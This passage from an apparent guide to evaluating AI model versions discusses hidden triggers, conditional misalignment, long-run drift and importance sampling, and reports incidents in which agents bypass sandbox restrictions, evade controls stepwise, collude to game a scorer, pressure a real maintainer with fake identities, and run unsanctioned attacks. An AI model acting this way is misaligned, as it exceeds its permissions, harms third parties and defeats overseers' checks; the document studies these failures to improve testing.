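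They call these strings "natural backdoors" and suggest that the models acquired them in training. Another possible explanation is that a long enough search over strings may be able to push a model towards almost any output. The models assign the strings extremely low probability, so ordinary users will practically never type one. The strings matter for a comparison of two versions mainly if the reference distribution includes attackers.

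### How accidental triggers differ from planted ones

Accidental triggers are in some ways easier to investigate than backdoors. Nobody has trained the model to respond only to an exact string, so developers can search with loose descriptions such as "a yes-or-no question about a sum" and let a language model fill in the wording. Nobody has tried to hide the cause either, so once developers know the behavior, they can look through their own training data and reward signals for what caused it, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

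Accidental triggers are harder to confirm when they change a model's behavior only some of the time. A planted backdoor can activate almost every time its trigger appears and almost never otherwise, so a few answers to a triggered prompt are enough to reveal it. Detecting a rise in the share of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power takes about 410 answers with the cue and 410 without it, by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. Each additional cue needs its own answers. A single piece of vulnerable code cannot confirm a trigger, because the model also writes some when the cue is absent.

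Suppose one conversation in a hundred contains a cue that raises B's failure rate from 1% to 3%. A fails 1% of the time with or without the cue. In a random sample of 3,000 conversations, about 30 contain the cue, and B fails in about one of those. B's overall rate is 1.02%, which the developer couldn't distinguish from A's 1%. To see the difference, they would have to choose the cue in advance and collect several hundred conversations that contain it.

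## Training fixes that leave bad behavior tied to certain contexts

Training meant to remove a bad behavior can also leave a trigger behind. The model then stops showing the behavior on ordinary test prompts but shows it again when a prompt resembles the training data that caused it.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly through emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, when models they had trained only to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

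Suppose version A has this problem and the developer trains version B to fix it. Both versions answer the same questions, and B gives no bad answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this result can be misleading for three common fixes: diluting the bad training data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and using "inoculation prompts" (explained below).

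Their standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. They usually sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. The researchers excluded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30. Since the questions make it easy for a model to express bad attitudes, the rates don't predict how often ordinary users would see such answers.

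### Diluting the bad examples

In one experiment, researchers trained models on 6,000 recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and all the others were safe. The researchers then asked the models two versions of each test question, one generic and one sea-themed.

GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These are selected examples, and the effect varied widely between questions. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a public benchmark of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem either. The problem was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned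 answers to several generic questions with only 10% poisonous recipes in the mix.

With the right cue, 4.3% of answers were misaligned, so about 70 answers are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Without the cue, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Without this cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mix with up to 90% insecure code. With the cue, the rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the data and 25.0% when it made up 90%. Diluting the insecure code therefore lowered the misalignment rate with the cue much less than the standard test suggests. GPT-4.1's rate likewise stayed below 2.1% without the cue but was 31.2% with it at the 20% mix.

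On some questions, the rate of misaligned answers to cued prompts peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and fell as the share rose further. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained six models at each of three mixes.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) repeated both experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. They replicated the recipe result, with 5.4% of answers misaligned without a cue and 17.8% with a sea-themed one. They did not replicate the insecure-code result, since at most 2.5% of answers were misaligned with or without the coding prompt. However, insecure code hardly misaligned this model even when undiluted, so there was little misalignment for the dilution to hide.

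### Training on good data afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After all 10,000, the misalignment rate was close to zero on the standard test and 0.41% with the coding system prompt, mostly on two of the eight questions.

This is much weaker evidence of a hidden problem. The researchers sampled about 2,400 answers with the cue, so 0.41% is about ten of them. The original experiments with insecure code had found a rate of about 65% on code-like prompts, so the later training had removed most of the cued misalignment. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, as did GPT-4o with a different set of good data.

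### Inoculation prompts

An inoculation prompt is an instruction that developers add to training examples to make the bad behavior in them look requested or acceptable. They remove it when the model goes into use, hoping the model will link the behavior to the instruction and behave well without it.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The trained model then gave misaligned answers under other system prompts, including harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

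In another experiment, the researchers used a dataset with 90 examples whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless ones. Each of the 90 questions included an instruction to answer in the same unusual format. After ordinary training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when told to answer in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the behavior.

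The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the name Hitler 0% of the time in some of these models and up to 90% in others, although they differed only in their random training seed, so testing one training run would tell a developer little about the next. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts close to it in meaning brought the persona back.

These experiments used example answers written by another model, whereas reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers (on-policy). Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning models on their own answers, and compared them with models fine-tuned on another model's answers. The training data were false answers to trivia questions, insecure code requested for a class, or bad security advice requested for a workshop. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when the test prompt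 contained the inoculation prompt or a similar teaching context.

| Model | Training data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | False trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice for a workshop | 11.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | False trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | False trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
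| Qwen3-32B | Bad security advice for a workshop | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy training removed the cued misalignment in two of GPT-4.1's three cases but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B on trivia. Including the written reasoning in the training answers also had mixed results, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1% but leaving Qwen3-32B's at 17.0%.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on only a few thousand example answers, and the researchers didn't test full reinforcement learning. They knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data themselves, and they think someone without that knowledge would be unlikely to guess the cues. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of emergent misalignment are sensitive to the small set of questions, the judge and the score thresholds used.

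### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to real conditions in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Their models learned to cheat in the company's own reinforcement learning environments for coding, with tricks such as ending the program before the tests could check it. The models then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

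According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests. The trigger here was the type of task, and agentic tasks are far more common than prompts containing an odd phrase. A developer who used only chat questions to compare the models before and after safety training would have seen what looked like a complete fix.

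Inoculation, which tells the model during reinforcement learning that the cheating is acceptable, worked better. It reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. These figures come from tests without the inoculation prompt, so they don't measure how the model behaves when a similar instruction appears in use. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on finished transcripts with the permission added afterward. Misalignment persisted, especially on agentic tests, which fits the weaker results for training on another model's answers.

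Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but misalignment was uneven. One version of Ai2's Olmo-7B gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the standard questions but misbehaved 65% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague. Inoculation had no clear benefit, and misalignment on the two most revealing tests was highest with inoculation prompts. The replication had no later stage of chat-style safety training, so it doesn't test the 70% figure.

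General safety tests can also miss differences between agents. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), several fine-tuned models scored similarly on benchmarks of toxicity, truthfulness and other general properties but differed clearly in agentic misalignment. Safety training on agent tasks may last longer. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the gains from this training survived later training for helpfulness.

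### Putting the changed data into the test

A developer may not know which training data is harmful, but they know which data they changed between models A and B. They can put cues from that data into the test prompts, such as topics, answer formats, standing instructions or the tools available to an agent.

Mai and Kaczér's experiments provide a model for such a test. They start with a question unrelated to the training data, such as how to make a quick buck, and write two versions of it. In one, the user first mentions rotating the company's admin passwords, which resembles training data about security. In the other, the user mentions reorganizing recipe cards and labeling spice jars. The second version is the control. It shows whether any extra sentence about the user's situation would have the same effect. For each version M of the model, the developer calculates

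cue effect(M) = rate(M, cue from the changed data) − rate(M, everyday cue)

and then compares cue effect(B) with cue effect(A). Using the same questions for both versions and both cues keeps differences in the questions from affecting the result.

Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about security, law or medicine, with and without 20% extra examples of good answers to general requests. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the model trained without the extra examples (A) and the model trained with them (B).

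| Bad advice about | A, no cue | B, no cue | A, cue from the data | B, cue from the data | B, everyday cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 36.0 | 1.9 | 63.4 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| Law | 37.7 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Medicine | 34.4 | 5.6 | 75.3 | 58.2 | 11.7 |

On medicine, the good examples removed 84% of the misalignment in the test without cues, but only 23% with medical cues. B's cue effect on medicine is 58.2 − 11.7 = 46.5 percentage points. The everyday cue is a better baseline than no cue, because the tests without cues also included extra versions of the questions in other formats. The reduction from A to B with cues may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers excluded A's incoherent answers, which were about 40% of its cued answers.

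The cue can also turn a question into a request for advice on the training topic. If a user mentions stomach pain before asking for help, a model that gives bad medical advice is repeating the narrow behavior it learned, not showing a new one. Mai and Kaczér used a language model to filter out such prompts. On the remaining medical prompts, B still gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time.

Their proposed fix replaced half of the good examples with copies that began with a sentence from the bad training prompts, such as a user worrying about security alerts, but kept the good answers. On medicine, this lowered the cued rate from 58.2% to 12.8%. Without a cue, the new model's rate was 6.0%, compared with 5.6% for B, so a developer who used only the standard questions would have picked B, the worse model. The fix works because it breaks the link between the topic and bad answers. In *Don't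 Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) did something similar for inoculation by pairing a small set of clean examples with varied ordinary prompts. In all six of their setups, this reduced unwanted behavior under prompts that didn't ask for it.

The changed data includes anything the developer added as a fix. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on good answers about a subject such as privacy made models more misaligned, mainly on that same subject. If B's training used inoculation prompts, the test should also include paraphrases and opposites of those prompts.

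Mai and Kaczér used eight questions, ten cues and ten answers per prompt, or 800 answers for each kind of cue. Testing A and B with both kinds of cue would take 3,200 answers for each changed batch of data. Testing 20 batches would take 64,000, about a fifth of the 300,000 answers in the running example. If a batch came from agent runs, a chat question that mentions code may not be enough of a cue. The developer would then need to give both versions agent tasks with the same kinds of tools, which cost far more per run.

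## Differences that appear only in long conversations and agent runs

In the running example, version B starts to misbehave after about 200 tool calls, so a test that stops after the first answer misses it. Long runs differ from single answers partly because small chances of misbehavior add up and partly because the model keeps reading its own earlier output. The model also follows its initial instructions less closely as the history grows. Long runs are so expensive that developers can do only a few.

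### Small chances add up

Let h be the chance that a single step of an agent run shows the behavior. If h is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the chance that a run of T steps shows the behavior at least once is

P(at least once in T steps) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

Suppose h is 0.01% for version A and 0.1% for version B.

| Steps in the run | Runs of A that show the behavior | Runs of B that show it |
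|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 39.3% | 99.3% |

A test of 3,000 single steps would produce about three failures from B and probably none from A. If the versions were identical and produced three failures between them, all three would come from the same version one time in four, so the developer might reasonably ignore the difference. But users who give B 200-step tasks would see almost one run in five go wrong.

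Under these assumptions, the developer doesn't strictly need long runs to see the difference. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, telling A from B with 80% power takes about 10,600 single steps per version or about 50 runs of 200 steps per version, which is nearly the same amount of testing (10,000 steps). A developer could measure h on single steps and calculate the corresponding rate for a whole run.

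A step-by-step comparison of two versions can miss a difference in how often a behavior appears per run if one version runs for longer. Suppose both versions have a 0.1% chance of showing the behavior at each step, but A stops after 50 steps and B continues for 400. The behavior then appears in 4.9% of A's runs and 33% of B's.

It also fails if the chance changes during the run. The general formula is

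P(at least once in T steps) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

where h₁ is the chance at the first step and each later term is the chance that the behavior appears at that step, given that it hasn't appeared before. For the late-run behavior, the terms are zero for roughly the first 200 steps and then close to 1. A test of opening prompts measures only h₁.

### A and B end up in different situations

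Versions A and B start from the same input, but each later step also depends on the version's own earlier outputs and tool results. If they take the same next action 99% of the time when given the same history, the chance that their histories still match after 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Two runs of model A would diverge by chance, but model B can also reach kinds of situations that A rarely or never reaches. Replaying a transcript written by A therefore leaves out part of the difference between the models, because B would not have produced that transcript.

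Write r(B → A) for the rate at which B misbehaves when it continues from points that A's runs reached, the same notation as for replayed traffic. The real difference between the versions is then

r(B → B) − r(A → A) = [ r(B → A) − r(A → A) ] + [ r(B → B) − r(B → A) ]

Part of the difference between model versions A and B is in how they respond to the same situations, which a developer can measure by replaying A's transcripts. The rest comes from the situations B gets into by itself.

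Suppose an agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. Version A usually reports the problem and stops, but keeps trying through ten failures in 1% of runs. Version B does so in 30%. After ten failures, either version bypasses the restriction 20% of the time, so A bypasses it in 0.2% of all runs and B in 6%. If the developer has B continue from A's transcripts at the point after ten failures, B bypasses the restriction as often as A does, and the developer sees no difference. Letting B finish a recorded run with simulated tools captures some of the difference, but only the part that develops after the replay begins.

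### Long histories weaken early instructions

The system prompt comes at the start of the model's input. The model produces each token from a weighted mix of information about the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to one. A 500-token system prompt makes up most of the input when a user has typed one sentence, but 0.5% of it once the input reaches 100,000 tokens. The weights can be uneven, and training can teach a model to keep attending to its instructions, but as the history grows, the instructions share the same total weight with more tokens.

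*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes this hypothesis, known as attention decay, to Li and others (2024). It and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) both describe their experiment, in which Meta's LLaMA-2-70B talked to a copy of itself and drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. The model is old and the conversation was artificial, but Robinette and others found in 2026 that several model architectures followed instructions less as conversations got longer.

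*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations that indicates how close the model is to its default persona, the helpful assistant character that developers train into it. GPT-5 played the user in conversations with Qwen3-32B, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. Qwen3-32B stayed within the assistant's normal range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed AI self-awareness.

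A developer who ran long conversations only on coding tasks could therefore miss this drift. The measurement is also of the model's internal state, and a model can move along the axis without giving a harmful answer, so the result shows where to look for changed behavior but not how often it occurs.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested four Anthropic models at 12 points along a much longer history, a coding session of 9,643 agent steps, and then extended the comparison to 23 models from 10 organizations. Some models drifted substantially, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted the size of the drift, so B may be less stable than A even if they come from the same family.

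Agents often compact their history when it grows too long, replacing it with a summary. In the *ContextEcho* experiments, this didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely did. The models continued a session that another model had written, so for most of them the experiments measure the equivalent of r(B → A). How far all 23 models would drift on their own output is still unknown.

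OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer, in a statement quoted by the press article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. In the company's example, a model correctly refers someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intentions, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

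A single-message test would record the referral and pass this model. However, OpenAI's statement gives no rates or lengths, so a developer can't use it to decide how long a test conversation should be. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for recognizing risk that emerges gradually, through subtle or changing cues. To evaluate such an update, the judge has to read the whole conversation, because the last message may look harmless by itself.

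### When the user explains the task bit by bit

Conversation length also affects how well models do ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, with the instructions either given in full in one message or revealed by a simulated user over several turns. Across six kinds of task, such as writing code, performance was on average 39% lower in the multi-turn conversations, although one of the paper's figures puts the drop at 35%.

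The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but most of the loss came from inconsistency between attempts at the same task. Models that made a mistake early in a conversation usually didn't recover. As with agents, the mistake carries forward, because a wrong assumption in the model's second reply becomes part of the input for its third.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation. They argue that the models keep their capability but misunderstand what the user means. A method aimed at this misunderstanding substantially reduced the drop.

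Either way, a developer comparing versions on complete instructions would measure the score users get when they explain everything at once. If A and B lose the same share of their performance in conversation, the ranking is still right. But suppose both solve 90% of tasks from complete instructions, and A loses 30% of its performance in conversation while B loses 45%. Then A solves 63% of tasks in conversation and B about 50%, but the comparison shows a tie. Liu and colleagues' result complicates this further, because the size of the loss depends partly on how the simulated user talks.

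### What a long run costs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. On Zero Energy, the hardest of these networks, the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

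Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A dozen runs are enough to show a difference that large, but too few to reveal much about rare behavior. If a developer sees no misbehavior in 12 runs, it could still occur in up to 22% of runs (95% upper bound).

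At $168 each, the 300 clean runs needed to put a rate below 1% would cost about $50,000, and putting it below 1 in 100,000 would cost about $50 million. These runs are unusually long, and most agent tasks cost far less. But even in shorter tasks, cost grows faster than length because the model rereads its history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 200-step run adds 200,000 tokens but makes the model read about 20 million, although providers usually charge less for text the model has already processed.

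Evaluators save money by limiting the resources an agent may use. AISI reports that raising these limits changes how capable models appear to be. The limits can also hide misbehavior, because a run that ends at step 150 can't show what would happen at step 200. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. This uses the budget better, but it can't reveal behavior that would appear only after the runs end.

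Limited testing time is another constraint. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the most concerning behaviors emerged only later, in monitored internal use, and long runs were hard to test in a short period. A run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy would not have finished within 24 hours.

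### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model the company built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that none of OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had caught, and the company paused access to it.

In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but it instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to publish them. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, then published the results. Earlier models had also tried to publish but gave up when they met the restrictions.

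This is close to the permission example above. The older models and the new one responded similarly to the conflicting instructions but differed in how long they kept trying. A short test with the same conflict might have shown that all of them would try to publish, but it would have missed that only the new one succeeds.

In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together got around a control that had blocked it. A judge that grades each step separately can pass all of them. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that checks the whole trajectory and can pause the session. It also wrote tests based on the incidents and found that models that did better on them behaved more safely in use.

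OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI notes that a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original misbehavior. Some of the improvement could therefore come from runs that went differently.

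All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no failure rates. The account is good evidence that the company's tests missed the behavior, but it doesn't show that their length was the only reason. The older tests may also have lacked the right kind of conflict or obstacle.

### Behavior that arises among many agents

A model's input can also include what other agents have written. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

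Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes about 1,200 agents that ran in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and used an unapproved message board. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting it.

A behavior that is rare when agents work separately can become common when they communicate. Suppose an agent working alone has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to cheat. Of 1,200 isolated agents, about one would find it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents share a message board, the others can then use the same method, so cheating can occur in most runs.

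Testing agents individually therefore doesn't measure how often a group turns to cheating, however many agents are tested. To estimate that rate, a developer would have to run a large group of agents together for hours or days and treat the group as one observation. The design effect is large because results within the group are strongly correlated, so 1,200 connected agents may provide little more information about the rate than a single observation would.

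The incident shows that isolation was part of the test conditions and that the developer's assumption about it was false. It doesn't show whether an earlier model would have done the same with the same opportunity.

### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026, AISI found that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. According to its *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. AISI had given the agents a cybersecurity task on simulated networks, with real internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off.

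In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The rate is 8.2% (Clopper-Pearson interval 4.0% to 14.6%), but that average combines very different models. According to AISI's figures, one of the ten runs was from an OpenAI model, and Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports 9 of 43 for Mythos 5.

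| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI also misconfigured the instructions in a number of runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. The unsanctioned behavior also occurred in some runs without this error. If the models didn't receive the faulty instructions equally often, part of the measured difference between them comes from the error.

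The opening steps alone would probably not have revealed the behavior. In the most serious case, the agent turned to the software project only after the methods the exercise intended had failed.

Asking the model what it would do can't replace a long run either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated re-creation of the evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue the task or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

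Both halves of this experiment begin with the same history, so the history alone can't explain the gap. A developer who asks two versions about such situations could get the right answer from both, even though one of them attacks far more often.

Anthropic ran its own replays of the incident. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These figures fairly compare how the models respond to that situation. But the 83% isn't the share of full runs in which Mythos 5 would attack, because every replay starts from a point it had already reached. The other models might seldom reach that point.

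Whether the model attacked depended heavily on the earlier history of the run. According to Infobae, when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that real people could be harmed, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped voluntarily in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and attributes it to the model's progress notes, in which it kept confirming that the plan was sound. The chance of misbehaving at each step in the compounding formula can therefore be tiny in one part of a run and close to 1 in another.

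AISI got a different result from a similar edit. It rewrote the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. Timing might explain the difference if AISI's summaries described an attack already in progress. Anthropic's warning about the consequences of the model's actions could also have been more effective than a statement about who the target was.

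Both organizations found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Test awareness is still a problem in long runs, which give a model more time to notice that its environment is artificial.

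### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of successive OpenAI models in long simulated runs. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software projects in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

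By the sample-size formula, about 40 runs per version are enough to detect a difference between 6.3% and 29.2% with 80% power. So a developer can feasibly detect a large change in a long-run behavior if they have a scenario that brings it out. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

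A shorter test might have reversed the models' ranking. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, so a test that ended at this request would have recorded it as the most careful of the three. In AISI's runs, the model received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

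AISI says the main limitation is that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation. It thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests favored Astra. Its launch announcement describes an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Astra's system card also reports that the model is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, notes that the launch announcement omits the independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks, although the system card describes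 them.

These results can all be correct because each uses a different reference distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that Astra misbehaved on 0.05% of ordinary tasks and Sol on 0.1%, that one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenario, and that the rates in that scenario held. Astra's extra attacks would then add about 0.002 percentage points to its overall failure rate, less than a twentieth of its 0.05-point advantage on ordinary tasks. Astra would be safer on average but more dangerous in that scenario, and an average over typical tasks wouldn't reveal the danger.

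The disagreement between the two scenario tests is more troubling. OpenAI built its evaluation from a known incident, and AISI also credits information from earlier incidents for its results. Yet Astra got a perfect score on one test and did worse than its predecessor on the other. A developer who turns an incident into a test learns about situations close to that incident. AISI adds that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an open technical problem.

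### What single replies can already show

Single-reply tests can still be useful for long conversations. Replays of real ChatGPT traffic forecast the rates of many chat behaviors to within a median factor of 1.5, and simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve those forecasts. This may be because a random sample of recorded messages includes some from late in long conversations, which B must answer with the full history in its input. Such a replay measures how well B follows its instructions after a long history, as long as A's histories resemble the ones B would have produced.

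That condition probably holds better in chat than in agent work. A user who wants a recipe will send much the same messages to both versions, and the conversation ends after a few turns. An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone intervenes, so the second bracket in the formula for diverging versions has more time to grow. The evidence for single-reply replay is therefore strongest for chat.

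Serious incidents in long runs also appear to be rare outside particular conditions. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four cybersecurity incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, where the model was told it had no internet access but a configuration error gave it some. Claude could have missed cases that a person would have recognized. Still, the pattern resembles triggered behavior, which is very rare overall but much more common in one specific situation.

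In the running example, the developer can cover part of both problems with the same budget of 300,000 answers. If they spend a tenth of it on 100 agent runs of 300 steps each, the late-run behavior will appear in the first one, because B shows it every time it gets that far. If some other misbehavior appears in none of the runs, the rule of three puts its rate below about 3% of such runs. The other 270,000 answers, sampled from fresh traffic, should still contain two or three of the rare harmful answers. The runs would cost more than a tenth of the money because the model has to read a growing history at every step.

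## Estimating small probabilities by sampling where failures are common

Two or three sightings of the rare harmful answer are too few to estimate reliably how often B produces it. To measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 20%, the developer would need about 2.5 million answers. Importance sampling can reduce that number by drawing answers from an altered model that misbehaves much more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

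### Sampling from an altered model

Call the model under test the target and its altered copy the proposal model. For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the target writes the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal model writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge finds the behavior in x and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability is then

P(behavior) = Σₓ p(x) × h(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [ p(x) / q(x) ] × h(x)

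The second sum is an average over answers from the proposal model, so the developer can estimate it by drawing n answers from that model and calculating

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight w(x) measures how much more or less likely the answer is under the target model than under the model it was sampled from. The developer can calculate it from the two models' token probabilities.

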